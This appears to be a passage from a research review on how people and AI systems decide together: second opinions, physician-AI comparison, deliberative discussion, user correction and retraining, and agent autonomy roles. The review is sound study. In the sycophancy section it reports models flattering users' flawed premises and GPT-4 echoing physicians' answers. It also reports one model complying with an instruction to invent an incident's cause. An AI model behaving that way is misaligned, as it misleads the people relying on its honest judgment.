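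Software combined these lists afterwards, so the results don't show what a doctor would do with the pooled list. Newer models miss fewer diagnoses, and we can't tell from this study how many of their misses a physician would catch.

### Leaving the person to combine the opinions

A formula can give a poor judge's opinion little weight, but people often don't know how much weight an opinion deserves. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested what happens when people see an AI's recommendation together with a second opinion. Online participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. The AI, based on the 2019 language model RoBERTa, classified 15 of them correctly.

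In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw the judgment of another online worker who had read the same review without the AI. Lu and colleagues chose workers who agreed with the AI either often, about half the time or seldom. In all three cases, overreliance fell, underreliance rose and accuracy did not change significantly. With the workers who agreed most often, overreliance fell by 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6. At those rates, second opinions improve accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 66% of the time.

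The second opinions were often poor. The agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report imply that the workers who agreed most with the AI were right about 72% of the time, and those who agreed least about 42% of the time. A good formula for combining judgments would have given the second group's opinions little weight, or even counted them in reverse. Participants became less likely to follow the AI when a worker disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right, but they did not follow it more when a worker agreed with it.

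In a second experiment, researchers told some of the 516 participants that the same second opinions came from another AI. The change in stated source made little difference. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions.

The third experiment had 336 participants, and two of its three groups could request a second opinion. Only about a third of the people in those groups ever did. Lu and colleagues took 31 people who had requested opinions from the workers who usually agreed with the AI, and matched them to similar people who could not request any. Overreliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, and underreliance did not rise significantly. Accuracy was 73% compared with 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who choose to ask may also differ from others in ways the matching missed, so this is only weak evidence that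 requested opinions work better than ones shown every time.

### Separate assessments and a written comparison

*From Tool to Teammate* tested whether an AI could help physicians by comparing its assessment with theirs. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians worked on the same cases as in the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, with the same time limit and scoring. This time, however, the researchers had customized GPT-4 to discuss diagnoses.

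For the 43 physicians in the AI-follow group, each case had these steps:

1. The physician assessed the case with the usual reference works and search engines.
2. The physician pasted the case and this assessment into the chat.
3. GPT-4 was supposed to analyse the case independently, giving five possible diagnoses and seven next steps.
4. It then wrote a synthesis listing where the two assessments agreed and disagreed, with comments on each.
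5. The physician could ask questions, and then kept or revised the original answers.

The other 27 physicians were in an AI-first group. They gave GPT-4 the case at the start and could ask for a synthesis.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI-follow | 82% |
| Physicians with AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

Both arrangements show augmentation, with estimated gains over usual resources of 6.8 percentage points for AI-follow (95% interval 4.0 to 9.6) and 9.9 points for AI-first (4.7 to 15). Neither shows synergy, because neither group scored higher than the AI alone. The AI averaged 87% according to the results section, but the researchers scored only 30 of its answers, so the physicians' shortfall could be due to chance. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can beat their unaided performance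 by always following a more accurate AI.

The 75% baseline came from the AI-follow group's first answers, so part of that group's gain may come from looking at the case again. The two AI groups did not differ significantly in overall score or time, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. In the AI-follow group, scores on those parts rose after the AI's input in 52 cases and fell in 12.

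In the AI-follow group, GPT-4's assessment was not independent of the physician's. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but those answers were already in the chat. The researchers checked 58 cases for overlap between the physicians' first three diagnoses and GPT-4's list. All three diagnoses appeared on the list in 48% of cases when they were in the chat, and in 3% when they were not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

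This overlap makes agreement between physician and AI less informative. It may also have reduced accuracy, though the researchers did not report separate scores for the AI's altered assessments. GPT-4 listed five diagnoses, however, so it might have added the physician's ideas without dropping its own best ones. Running the AI on the case in a separate session, before it receives the physician's answers, would avoid the problem.

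It is also unclear how much the conversation itself helped. Fourteen physicians in the AI-follow group never wrote anything beyond the required input, yet all of them changed some of their answers. Physicians in this study did better with AI than those in the 2024 trial, but they had more experience with language models, and a facilitator had shown them how to enter the whole case. Any of these differences could explain the improvement.

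### Discussing one reason at a time

The physicians' AI compared whole assessments. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) instead built a system called Deliberative AI that breaks an opinion into parts, so a person can accept some of the AI's reasons and dispute others. They tested it with 153 people who predicted whether a university would admit four simulated applicants to graduate study.

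The parts, or dimensions, were the facts in an application, such as grades, test scores and the strength of recommendation letters. Participants first stated how much each one raised or lowered the applicant's chance of admission. The system then showed the AI's figures for the same dimensions, which came from a simple linear model trained on other simulated applications. The system flagged any difference of more than 15 percentage points and invited the person to discuss it. GPT-3.5-turbo conducted the conversation, using statistics from the linear model and its training data.

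After an exchange, the AI revised its figure by taking a weighted average:

new AI view = [(1 − U) × AI's view + S × person's view] ÷ (1 − U + S)

U is the AI's uncertainty and S is the strength of the person's argument, both from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5-turbo scored S on nine criteria, including clarity, logic and evidence. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 points to the chance of admission, and the person estimates that they subtract 5. If U is 0.2 and S is 0.4, the AI's estimate gets twice the weight of the person's, and the new figure is +7. With a stronger argument, where S is 0.8, the new figure would be +4.

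The formula moves the AI's figure towards the person's in proportion to how good an argument sounds. Unless S is zero, this happens even if the person is wrong. The AI's figure also can't move beyond the person's when an argument reveals something that both had overlooked.

Ma and colleagues compared the system with an ordinary AI-follow design that showed the AI's prediction and an explanation.

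| | Prediction with explanation | Deliberative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Overreliance | 65% | 47% |
| Underreliance | 29% | 32% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 51% | 23% |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

The differences in accuracy, overreliance, switching and time were statistically significant. A third group worked without AI and took a median of 23 seconds. People with Deliberative AI were not significantly more accurate than this group, so the experiment does not establish augmentation or synergy.

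Most of the improvement over ordinary explanations came from people following the AI less. This helped because Ma and colleagues chose difficult applicants, for whom the AI was right only about half the time. If the reliance rates in the table stayed the same, ordinary explanations would lead to more correct answers once the AI was right more than about 86% of the time. That threshold is very uncertain because the small difference in underreliance could be due to chance.

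Discussing separate dimensions helped some people find a specific fault. The linear model added 11 points for applicants from the United States and subtracted 4 for those from Asia, and 15 of the 48 people using Deliberative AI noticed this bias. Someone who spots such a fault can reject that part of the AI's reasoning and keep the rest. But people using Deliberative AI were less satisfied than those who worked alone. Some thought the AI changed its position too easily, while others thought it didn't compromise enough.

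### Holding a view and giving way

For a discussion to improve decisions, the AI has to keep a correct view when someone disputes it and change a wrong one when given a good reason. Many language models tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with people at the expense of accuracy. *From Tool to Teammate* suggests this may be why GPT-4's assessments resembled the physicians', and attributes the tendency to training that rewards answers people like.

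As with overrides, even a few bad changes do more harm when the AI is more accurate. If an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and changes 5% of its right answers when people object, it has to correct at least 45% of its wrong answers to avoid becoming less accurate overall.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested whether four models from 2025 would challenge a manager's flawed premises. One premise was that 100 users in the first month would count as "broad market adoption" of a product for a worldwide problem. Another required half of the customers who bought bottles to switch to tubes while bottle sales stayed the same. The last was that the model should invent the cause of an incident to meet a customer's deadline.

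| Flawed premise | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 Chat | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target far too low for the goal | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Challenged |
| Impossible arithmetic | Noted the problem but complied | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |
| Instruction to lie | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |

Three of the four models refused to lie, but only one questioned the unambitious target. An adviser may therefore refuse unethical requests and still fail to point out an ordinary mistake. The table contains only 12 responses, too few to rank the models. Every premise was wrong, so a model that objected to everything, like the devil's advocate described earlier, would have got a perfect result. A fuller test would include sound objections and continue the argument for several turns.

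A model can also make a mistake because it lacks information the person has. Ozturk Birim and colleagues wrote 30 business scenarios with three ambiguities in each, such as conflicting goals or an undefined target. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 96% of the ambiguities and wrote questions about them. Management experts answered the questions, and the model then recommended a decision for each scenario with none, two or all three of its ambiguities resolved.

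Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the written recommendations from 1 to 5, but nobody carried out the decisions. The average score for respecting the manager's constraints rose from 3.15 with no ambiguities resolved to 4.53 with all three resolved, and the scores for justification and overall soundness also improved. The scores for how easily a manager could act on the advice hardly changed, so a manager who saw only the finished plan could easily miss that the model had guessed what the goal was.

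## Do decisions improve when users can correct or retrain the model?

A manager who clears up an ambiguity for a language model gets a better recommendation, but may have to clear it up again in the next case. Correcting the model itself could make the improvement last longer. Corrections can make a model more accurate, but few experiments have tested whether people then make better decisions with it. The clearest benefit so far is that people are more willing to use a model they can adjust, which improves their decisions only if the model is better than they are.

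### Four ways to influence a model

Users can influence a model in ways that differ in what changes and for how long.

| What the user changes | Example | What happens to the model | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output | A planner raises a sales forecast from 100 to 120 | Nothing | At once, for that forecast |
| The inputs, or the features the model uses | A birdwatcher tells an image classifier to compare only the beak | It computes a new answer but is otherwise the same | At once, for that picture |
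| The training data | A radiologist redraws an outline, and developers retrain the model on it | Its parameters change (the numbers that turn inputs into answers) | After the next update, for all later cases |
| The objective | Nurses decide that a missed emergency is as bad as ten false alarms | Developers retrain it for the new goal or move its threshold | After that change, for all later cases |

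Instructing a chatbot is easy to confuse with retraining it. When a user tells a chatbot to write shorter reports, the instruction only becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next answer. Some chatbots save such instructions and add them to later conversations, so the effect lasts even though the model's parameters stay the same. The parameters change only if the developer trains the model on users' instructions or edits.

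Users can sometimes change the objective with a simple control. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an assistant that looks for meeting requests in emails. Users could move a slider to make it catch more requests but raise more false alarms, or raise fewer false alarms but miss more requests. This let them choose which error to reduce without labelling any emails.

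Researchers have rarely tested systems that let users correct or retrain the model. Lai and colleagues surveyed over 100 papers on human-AI decision-making and listed three in which users gave the model feedback or personalized it, four in which they controlled its outcomes and three in which they chose its input data. The survey left out papers whose aim was to improve the model, so it undercounts work on retraining. But Raees, Meijerink and colleagues (2024), in *From Explainable to Interactive AI*, looked for studies in which users deliberately interacted with an AI and knew what effect they were having. Of the 54 studies they kept, only three let users actively modify the system. Another 23 let users give feedback, but it was often stored for developers to use in a later version. Only four of the 54 were in high-stakes areas such as medicine.

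### The interactive machine learning loop

In interactive machine learning, the model makes a prediction, the user corrects it, the model updates, and the user inspects the result before making another correction. This differs from ordinary training mainly because the user sees the effect of a correction quickly enough to respond to it. Raees and colleagues trace the field to Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003).

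Suppose a housing association uses a model to sort tenants' messages into urgent and routine. The model ignores short words like "in" and gives every other word a weight. It labels a message urgent if the weights of its words add up to more than 0.

1. The model predicts that "Gas smell in kitchen" is routine, because its weights add up to −1.
2. A member of staff corrects the label to urgent.
3. The model updates by adding 2 to the weight of every word in the message.
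4. The member of staff inspects some other messages and finds that "Bin smell in kitchen" is now urgent too.

The staff member corrects the second message to routine, and the model subtracts 2 from the weight of each word in it. The table shows the weights at each stage. The last row shows what would have happened if the first correction had changed only the weight of "gas".

| | gas | smell | kitchen | bin | Gas message | Bin message |
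|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1, routine | −2, routine |
| After the first correction | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 5, urgent | 2, urgent |
| After the second correction | 2 | −1 | 0 | −3 | 1, urgent | −4, routine |
| First correction limited to "gas" | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1, urgent | −2, routine |

The label showed that the model's answer was wrong but not which word mattered, so the model changed all three and created a new error. A user who can also indicate which word mattered needs to make only one correction.

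In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza and colleagues set out explanatory debugging, in which the system shows which features led to its answer and the user corrects both the answer and the explanation. They found that this helped users understand the system and correct its mistakes. Raees and colleagues report that users of one explanatory system corrected its mistakes twice as efficiently as users of a traditional one.

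Correcting an explanation also helps when a model gets the right answer for a bad reason. If the model had labelled the gas message urgent because of the word "kitchen", a user who checked only the answers would have found nothing to correct.

Most modern models don't have a separate weight for each word that a user could edit, but a system can turn the user's correction into new training examples. If a user says that only "gas" matters, the system can write variations such as "gas smell in hall" and "gas leak in bathroom", label them all urgent and retrain on them. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Teso and Kersting in which such examples improved both the model's performance and its explanations compared with active learning, where the system picks the cases it would learn most from and asks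 a person only to label them. In the housing example, it might pick messages with a total close to 0.

These results are about improving models and don't show whether people make better decisions with the improved models, which also depends on how people respond to the models' new answers.

### Telling an image classifier where to look

Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested decisions directly in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*. They used CHM-Corr, a classifier that identifies birds in photos. It finds the 50 most similar training photos, divides the new photo into a grid of 49 squares, and compares squares between photos. Sometimes it compares squares that contain only background.

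Eighteen people who knew machine learning, most of them graduate students, made 1,400 decisions. Each time, they saw the model's answer and accepted or rejected it. With the static explanation, they saw five photographs of the predicted species, with lines linking the squares that matched. With the interactive version, they could also choose which squares the model should compare, see its new answer and explanation, and try again. In one example, the model mistook a cardinal for a summer tanager when it compared only squares from the body, but got the answer right once the user added the beak.

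Nguyen and colleagues chose pictures so that the model was right on half of them. The table shows how often participants correctly accepted or rejected the model's first answer.

| | Static explanation | Interactive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| Model's first answer right | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Model's first answer wrong | 60.1% | 59.4% |

Being able to redirect the model made no significant difference, and it did not help people catch the model's errors. The experiment had only 18 participants, and their accuracy varied a lot, so a modest benefit is still possible.

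| Model's first answer | Answer after redirection | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Unchanged | 90.8% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong one | 75.2% |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 52.6% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong one | 62.1% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right one | 65.4% |

People were more likely to reject the first answer if it changed, which helped when that answer was wrong and hurt when it was right. They took an unchanged answer as a reason to accept it, even though a wrong answer can also stay the same after redirection. Judging by the averages, the model changed roughly a quarter of its right answers and more than half of its wrong ones, so a change was some evidence that the first answer was wrong, but not reliable evidence.

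When participants had steered the model to the right species, they still accepted its original wrong answer about a third of the time. Choosing between "cardinal" and "summer tanager" requires some knowledge of the birds, and the interface gave people more answers but not that knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two other reasons: the birds were mostly large and centred in the picture, so the model was usually focused on the right area already, and the classifier was often too weak to find the right species wherever it focused. Controlling a model's attention can correct only errors caused by focusing on the wrong area, and only if the user knows which area is right.

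### More use is not the same as better decisions

People often refuse to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. In three studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), people chose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's, and were rewarded for accuracy. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even very slightly, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result.

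In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a new task and 280 people. Participants predicted how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. They knew the model's average error was 80 bicycles. Before making 20 predictions, people in two of the three groups chose once whether to rely on the model or work without it. People in the third group always saw the model's prediction and could change it freely.

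| | No changes allowed | Changes of up to 50 allowed | Any change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the model | 51.1% | 73.9% | No choice |
| Average error (bicycles) | 128.3 | 109.5 | 100.0 |

Letting people adjust the model's predictions led more of them to choose the model, and both groups that could adjust predictions had significantly smaller errors than the group that couldn't. But all three groups did worse on average than the model alone, which would have had an error of about 80.

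The averages also suggest that the second group did better because more people used the model, not because their adjustments improved it. If the model's error was 80 on these cases too, the people in the first group who worked without it must have had an average error of about 179. If those who refused the model in the second group did equally badly, the people who used and adjusted it had an average error of about 85, slightly worse than the model alone.

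Of the 165 people who saw predictions they could change, 67 did better than the model, but the others lost more accuracy than these 67 gained. Nobody could tell beforehand who would beat the model. Limiting adjustments to 50 bicycles prevents the largest mistaken changes, although error did not differ significantly between limited and unlimited adjustment.

Bohlen and colleagues also showed half of the participants graphs of how each factor affected the model's predictions. The graphs had no significant effect on how many people chose the model (64% with them, 60% without) or on their errors. People seem to care more about being able to change a prediction than about understanding how the model produced it.

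Users can also have some control over how the algorithm is built. Bohlen and colleagues cite Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), who compared control over the process with control over the outcome, as evidence that letting people choose the training algorithm can reduce algorithm aversion. In business forecasting, *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that people who choose the model and its settings can be more satisfied and make fewer adjustments afterwards. They are often good at avoiding the worst model, even if they don't always pick the best one. Choosing a model may be a better use of their judgment than adjusting every forecast, since one good choice improves all the forecasts.

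Using an algorithm more improves decisions when it is more accurate than the people using it, as it was in the bicycle experiment. If it were less accurate, the same slight control could lead people to adopt a worse forecast. People who would have accepted the algorithm's answers anyway may also do worse once they can change them. Sele and Chugunova (2024) reported that putting a human in the loop of automated decisions increased uptake but decreased accuracy.

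### Correcting a model can make it seem worse

People may also trust a model less after correcting it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked 153 people to check 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes and put errors in 18 of the photographs. Some participants deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, believing that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds. The others only said whether the boxes in each photograph were correct, and believed that their answers would go to the researchers.

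The people who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. This was true whether the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds, fell by the same amount or stayed at 80%. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error takes effort, which makes the error more memorable than a correct answer that needs no action.

The two groups differed in both what they did and what they believed, so the 2026 paper by Honeycutt and colleagues tested these factors separately. It reused the data from two of the earlier groups and added two new ones, for 107 people in total, with accuracy always at 80%. Believing the system was learning made no difference. People who corrected boxes thought the system had got worse over time, more so than people who only judged its answers. The abstract also reports that correcting boxes lowered trust and perceived accuracy,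 but neither difference was statistically significant in the detailed results, so the evidence for a loss of trust rests mainly on the 2020 experiment.

The effect disappeared in two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students. A simple classifier labelled passages from textbooks as history or computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants could replace those words with better ones. They trusted the classifier as much as participants who gave simpler feedback or none did. Every group thought the classifier became more accurate, although its accuracy stayed at 80%.

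Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference lies in how subjective the correction is. A box is either on a face or not, so fixing it means correcting the model's mistake, while choosing the most informative words is a matter of opinion and feels more like teaching. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, the word lists partly explained the classifier's answers, and the boxes did not.

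None of these systems learned anything, which let the researchers study the act of correcting separately from any real improvement. The experiments therefore can't show how people respond when their corrections work. Participants also had to give feedback on every item, whereas most real users do so only when they want to. Users could rely too little on a model they underrate, or too much on one they wrongly think is improving.

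### When corrections make the model worse

A wrong correction can do more damage than a wrong override, because retraining on it can spoil many decisions instead of one. As with overrides, the risk grows as the model improves. Suppose a user corrects 80% of the model's errors and wrongly changes 5% of its right answers. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| Model's accuracy | Good corrections | Bad corrections | Share of corrections that are bad |
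|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| 90% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 98% | 16 | 49 | 75% |

The same careful user who helps the weakest model would mostly teach the strongest one mistakes.

Accurate corrections can still skew the model if they come from a narrow sample. Suppose only the housing association's night staff send corrections. Most messages at night are urgent, so each correction strengthens the model's association between common words like "kitchen" and urgency, until it starts classifying ordinary daytime requests as emergencies. Honeycutt and colleagues point out a similar problem with systems that learn from clicks, which recommend more of what people have already chosen, so the range of recommendations can shrink over time.

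Users can also pass their biases on to a model they adapt. In a study of pathologists cited by Raees and colleagues, Cai and colleagues warned that subjective interpretations could bias such a model and lead to wrong decisions. Even when the corrections are good, a model trained on one person's judgments will tend to make that person's mistakes. It may become more accurate overall, but the person will catch fewer of the remaining errors because those are mistakes the person would make too.

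Several safeguards reduce these risks. The most basic is to test every update, before anyone relies on it, on a set of cases with carefully checked answers, both overall and for each important group. In the housing example, developers would have caught the false alarm right after the first correction if their test set had contained the bin message. Developers should also keep the previous version so they can restore it. They can guard against individual mistakes by requiring two people to agree on a correction, or by giving more weight to people whose past corrections proved right. They can guard against narrow samples by asking for labels on randomly chosen cases as well as those that users happen to notice. Raees and colleagues describe a more restrictive system that lets people intervene only when the AI has no confidence in its decision. This avoids many needless corrections, but it also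 stops people from correcting the AI's confident errors.

A model that never learns from its users has risks too, because the world it was trained on changes. For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve criminal investigators in the United Kingdom. They said that offenders' behaviour and government guidance keep changing and that an AI system would have to keep up. Some were happy to give it feedback to learn from. One wanted it to adapt when a new kind of information became common in the data, but not from week to week. Slower updates would also give time to check whether the change was real. The investigators expected to review difficult inputs and validate the system's output themselves, and they expected technical experts to monitor the system regularly.

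## What do people contribute when the AI drafts, plans and acts?

Many AI systems now produce a plan, a document or a finished piece of work instead of a single answer. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The model described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, can fill in online forms, update customer records, do research on the web and draft summaries in a document editor. People who work with agents set the aim, supply facts the AI lacks, edit and redirect the work, and decide whether to use it. In the experiments so far, people with an AI have done better than people alone, and better than an AI working from a single request. But no experiment in this section measured people alone, the AI alone and both together on the same task, so none can establish synergy.

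### One decision memo from request to sign-off

Suppose the director of a housing association must decide whether to keep repairing the boilers in a block of flats or replace them, and asks an AI agent for a memo.

1. The director sets the aim, which is to find the cheaper option.
2. The director supplies context by giving the agent the repair invoices and a supplier's quote.
3. The agent proposes a plan to compare costs over 20 years, the working life of a new boiler. The director can change it.
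4. The agent drafts the memo. Repairs cost £40,000 a year. New boilers cost £500,000, plus £5,000 a year for servicing. Over 20 years that makes £800,000 for repairs and £600,000 for replacement, so the memo recommends replacement.
5. The director edits the draft or sends it back with instructions.
6. The director signs it off, and the agent places the order.

Suppose the director knows that the association will demolish the block in ten years. Over ten years, repairs cost £400,000 and replacement costs £550,000, so the association should keep repairing. Replacement pays off only if the block stands for more than about 14 years. The memo's arithmetic is correct, so checking it would not reveal the problem. The director's most valuable contribution is telling the agent about the demolition. The agent can use that fact most easily at step 2 or 3, before it has written a memo based on the wrong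 period.

### Five roles for the user

How easily that fact gets into the memo depends on the role the agent's design gives the director. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five such roles. It defines an agent's autonomy as how far its designers intend it to work without the user, and treats this as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action. The table applies the five roles to the boiler memo.

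| Role | What the person does | How the demolition date gets into the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and runs the work, and calls on the agent for help with parts of it | The director chooses the period when setting up the comparison |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, edits anything and can take over | The director changes "20 years" in the shared plan |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and answers questions, but may be unable to edit the work or take over | The agent asks how long the block will stand, or the director comments on the plan |
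| Approver | Responds when the agent gets stuck or wants permission for an important action | The director spots the assumption at sign-off |
| Observer | Watches a log and can only switch the agent off | It doesn't, unless it was in the request or the files |

An agent asks questions of both consultants and approvers, so the difference between the two roles is easy to miss. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with the format of a report. The agent might ask a user acting as a consultant what the report should be like, whereas it would ask an approver to confirm the casual, bullet-pointed document it has already settled on.

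More involvement isn't always better. Feng and colleagues recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that requires expertise, and for people who want to develop a skill. The approver role suits work with many small decisions whose errors do little harm. They also acknowledge that users can make the result worse, for instance when the material is too complex for them. A person who overrides a more accurate AI can also make the result worse.

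One proposed experiment would test how much user involvement an agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen standard, a user approves or rejects its actions in the next round, then gives feedback, and so on until the agent reaches the standard. This would usefully complement ordinary tests, most of which measure only what an agent can do alone.

### The Human Agency Scale

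*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) introduced a second scale, which starts from the task instead of the agent's design. According to *From Tool to Agent* (2026), the scale's developers applied it to 844 tasks in 104 occupations. The last column below roughly matches the scale to the five roles.

| Level | Division of work | Nearest role |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI acts alone | Observer |
| H2 | The AI needs minimal human input | Approver |
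| H3 | The person and the AI are equal partners | Collaborator |
| H4 | The person leads and the AI assists | Operator |
| H5 | The person keeps complete control | None |

The consultant falls between H2 and H3. The two scales put the arrangements in much the same order, although a high number means more human control on one and more agent autonomy on the other. A particular case can still be placed differently on each. If the director uses an agent built for collaboration but accepts every proposal without reading it, the director is a collaborator according to the agent's design, but the way the work is done is closer to H2.

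Researchers can also use the scale to compare what workers want with what experts think AI can do. Experts rated 16 of the 104 occupations as mainly H1. Editing was the only occupation in which workers mainly wanted H5. *From Tool to Agent* cautions that such preferences don't show what happens once an employer has installed a system and decided who has authority over it and who answers for the results.

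### When approval becomes accept-or-reject again

An approver who receives a finished memo with a "yes" and a "no" button is in the same position as a radiologist judging a recommendation. If approving a bad memo and stopping a good one matter equally, the approver too improves decisions only by stopping more bad memos than good ones.

Judging a whole document is also harder than judging one answer. Suppose a memo contains 30 factual statements, each with an independent 98% chance of being right. The chance that all 30 are right is about 55% (0.98³⁰), so nearly half of such memos contain an error. If one statement is wrong, a director who can only approve or reject the memo must either let the error through or discard 29 correct statements. A director who can edit the memo avoids this choice, as the intensive-care clinicians did when they adopted only part of the AI's advice on sepsis.

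Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may lose interest and rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes. The agent may also fail to identify which of its actions are important enough to need permission. In a study by Shome and colleagues, cited in *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), people working with agents were unsure of their own role, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over. Some hesitated to give an instruction because they couldn't predict how much the agent would do in response.

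Approving the plan before the agent starts work would avoid some of these problems. The director can read "compare costs over 20 years" in a few seconds and change it with almost no effort. The same assumption is much easier to overlook on page six of a polished memo.

### How people used Claude in 249,834 conversations

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how much control people keep in practice. They analysed 249,834 conversations that Anthropic sampled at random from its Claude.ai chatbot between 25 April and 9 May 2026. To protect users' privacy, the Stanford University researchers never read the conversations. A language model labelled each one, and an Anthropic tool called Clio gave the researchers totals for groups of similar conversations.

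The person led and the AI assisted (H4) in 72% of conversations. Another 18.2% were mostly or wholly AI-driven (H1 or H2), but this share varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Mostly or wholly AI-driven |
|---|---|
| Creating presentations | 58.7% |
| Converting documents to another format | 53.3% |
| Creating spreadsheets | 42.9% |
| Personal medical guidance | 4.9% |
| Fixing consumer hardware | 4.2% |

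People kept less control when they could describe the result in one request and errors were easy to correct. But the type of task alone didn't determine how much control they kept, since nearly every type included conversations across the whole scale.

Of the chatbot conversations whose stakes were clear enough to rate, 44% concerned consequential tasks, such as an important email to a client, and 12% concerned high-stakes ones, such as a contract. Unmodified use of the AI's output fell from 21% on trivial tasks to 13% on high-stakes ones, and the average conversation grew from 6.5 turns to 12.4. People made their requests more precise as the stakes rose, but they didn't break high-stakes tasks into smaller steps any more than consequential ones.

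Other forms of engagement changed less steadily as the stakes rose. People substantially reworked the output in 46% of conversations about trivial tasks, 60% of those about consequential tasks and 52% of those about high-stakes tasks. At the highest stakes they more often asked the AI to explain its output (21%, compared with 11% for consequential tasks). Shao, Zhao and colleagues worry that this pattern weakens human oversight where it matters most. Asking for an explanation might also be a sign of care, because someone who asks what a clause means before signing a contract is checking it. The labels don't show whether these requests reflect weaker oversight or more care.

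About half of the conversations (49.7%) contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. The most common cause, in 42.0% of these cases, was faults on both sides, typically a vague request that the AI misinterpreted. In 78.7% of conversations with friction, people actively tried to fix the problem. Friction led to clarification, refinement or learning 81.5% of the time when people challenged the AI's reasoning, and 76.8% of the time when they corrected a factual error. Rewording the same request was less successful, probably because it gave the AI little new information.

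These figures depend heavily on the labelling model. The researchers developed each label on ten conversations from a different collection, and at first the model's labels matched their own only 56% of the time. They rewrote the model's instructions until the labels matched on all ten. Because they used the same ten conversations to improve the instructions and to check them, the perfect score is only weak evidence of accuracy on the quarter of a million conversations behind these figures.

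The 72% figure refers to who steered the conversation, so a person who asks ten questions about a symptom and then does exactly what the AI suggests may still count as leading. The data exclude Anthropic's agent products (Claude Code and Claude Cowork) and any edits people made after leaving the chat. Nobody measured whether the AI's help improved the contracts, spreadsheets or medical decisions.

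### Professionals working with agents

In *Kolab*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) studied longer work of the kind that agents do. They recorded the screens of 50 professionals from 40 occupations, for 115 hours in all, as they worked on problems from their own jobs with Claude and sometimes other AI tools. Two people labelled 692 instances of the professionals responding to the AI's output. The professionals adopted the output unchanged in 65.9% of instances, modified it in 19.1% and rejected it in 15.0%. One architect, for example, kept the zoning of Claude's floor plan but rebuilt the walls in design software to fix the lobby and storage areas.

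Hayati and colleagues found a far higher rate of unmodified use than the Claude.ai study did, but they labelled individual outputs, while the Claude.ai study gave each conversation one label for the main way the person used the output. Someone who accepts seven small pieces of work and then rewrites the final report could count as seven adoptions in Hayati and colleagues' study and one adaptation in the Claude.ai study.

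The professionals made much of their contribution outside the chat, where the AI had no access to it. Hayati and colleagues tested whether AI models could predict if a professional would adopt, modify or reject an output. GPT-6 scored 51.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 39.1% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. An agent that can't predict which parts of its work a person will reject has little basis for deciding when to stop and ask. Strong models did involve the person at the right times in the shared maze described earlier, but in that task they could count the steps on each route.

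An agent's skill at a task also seems partly separate from its skill at working with people. *RealCLI* (2026) tested both on the same tasks, using 33 configurations of agents that work through typed commands. Agents with similar task success could differ in how well they collaborated.

### Is joint work better than the agent's work alone?

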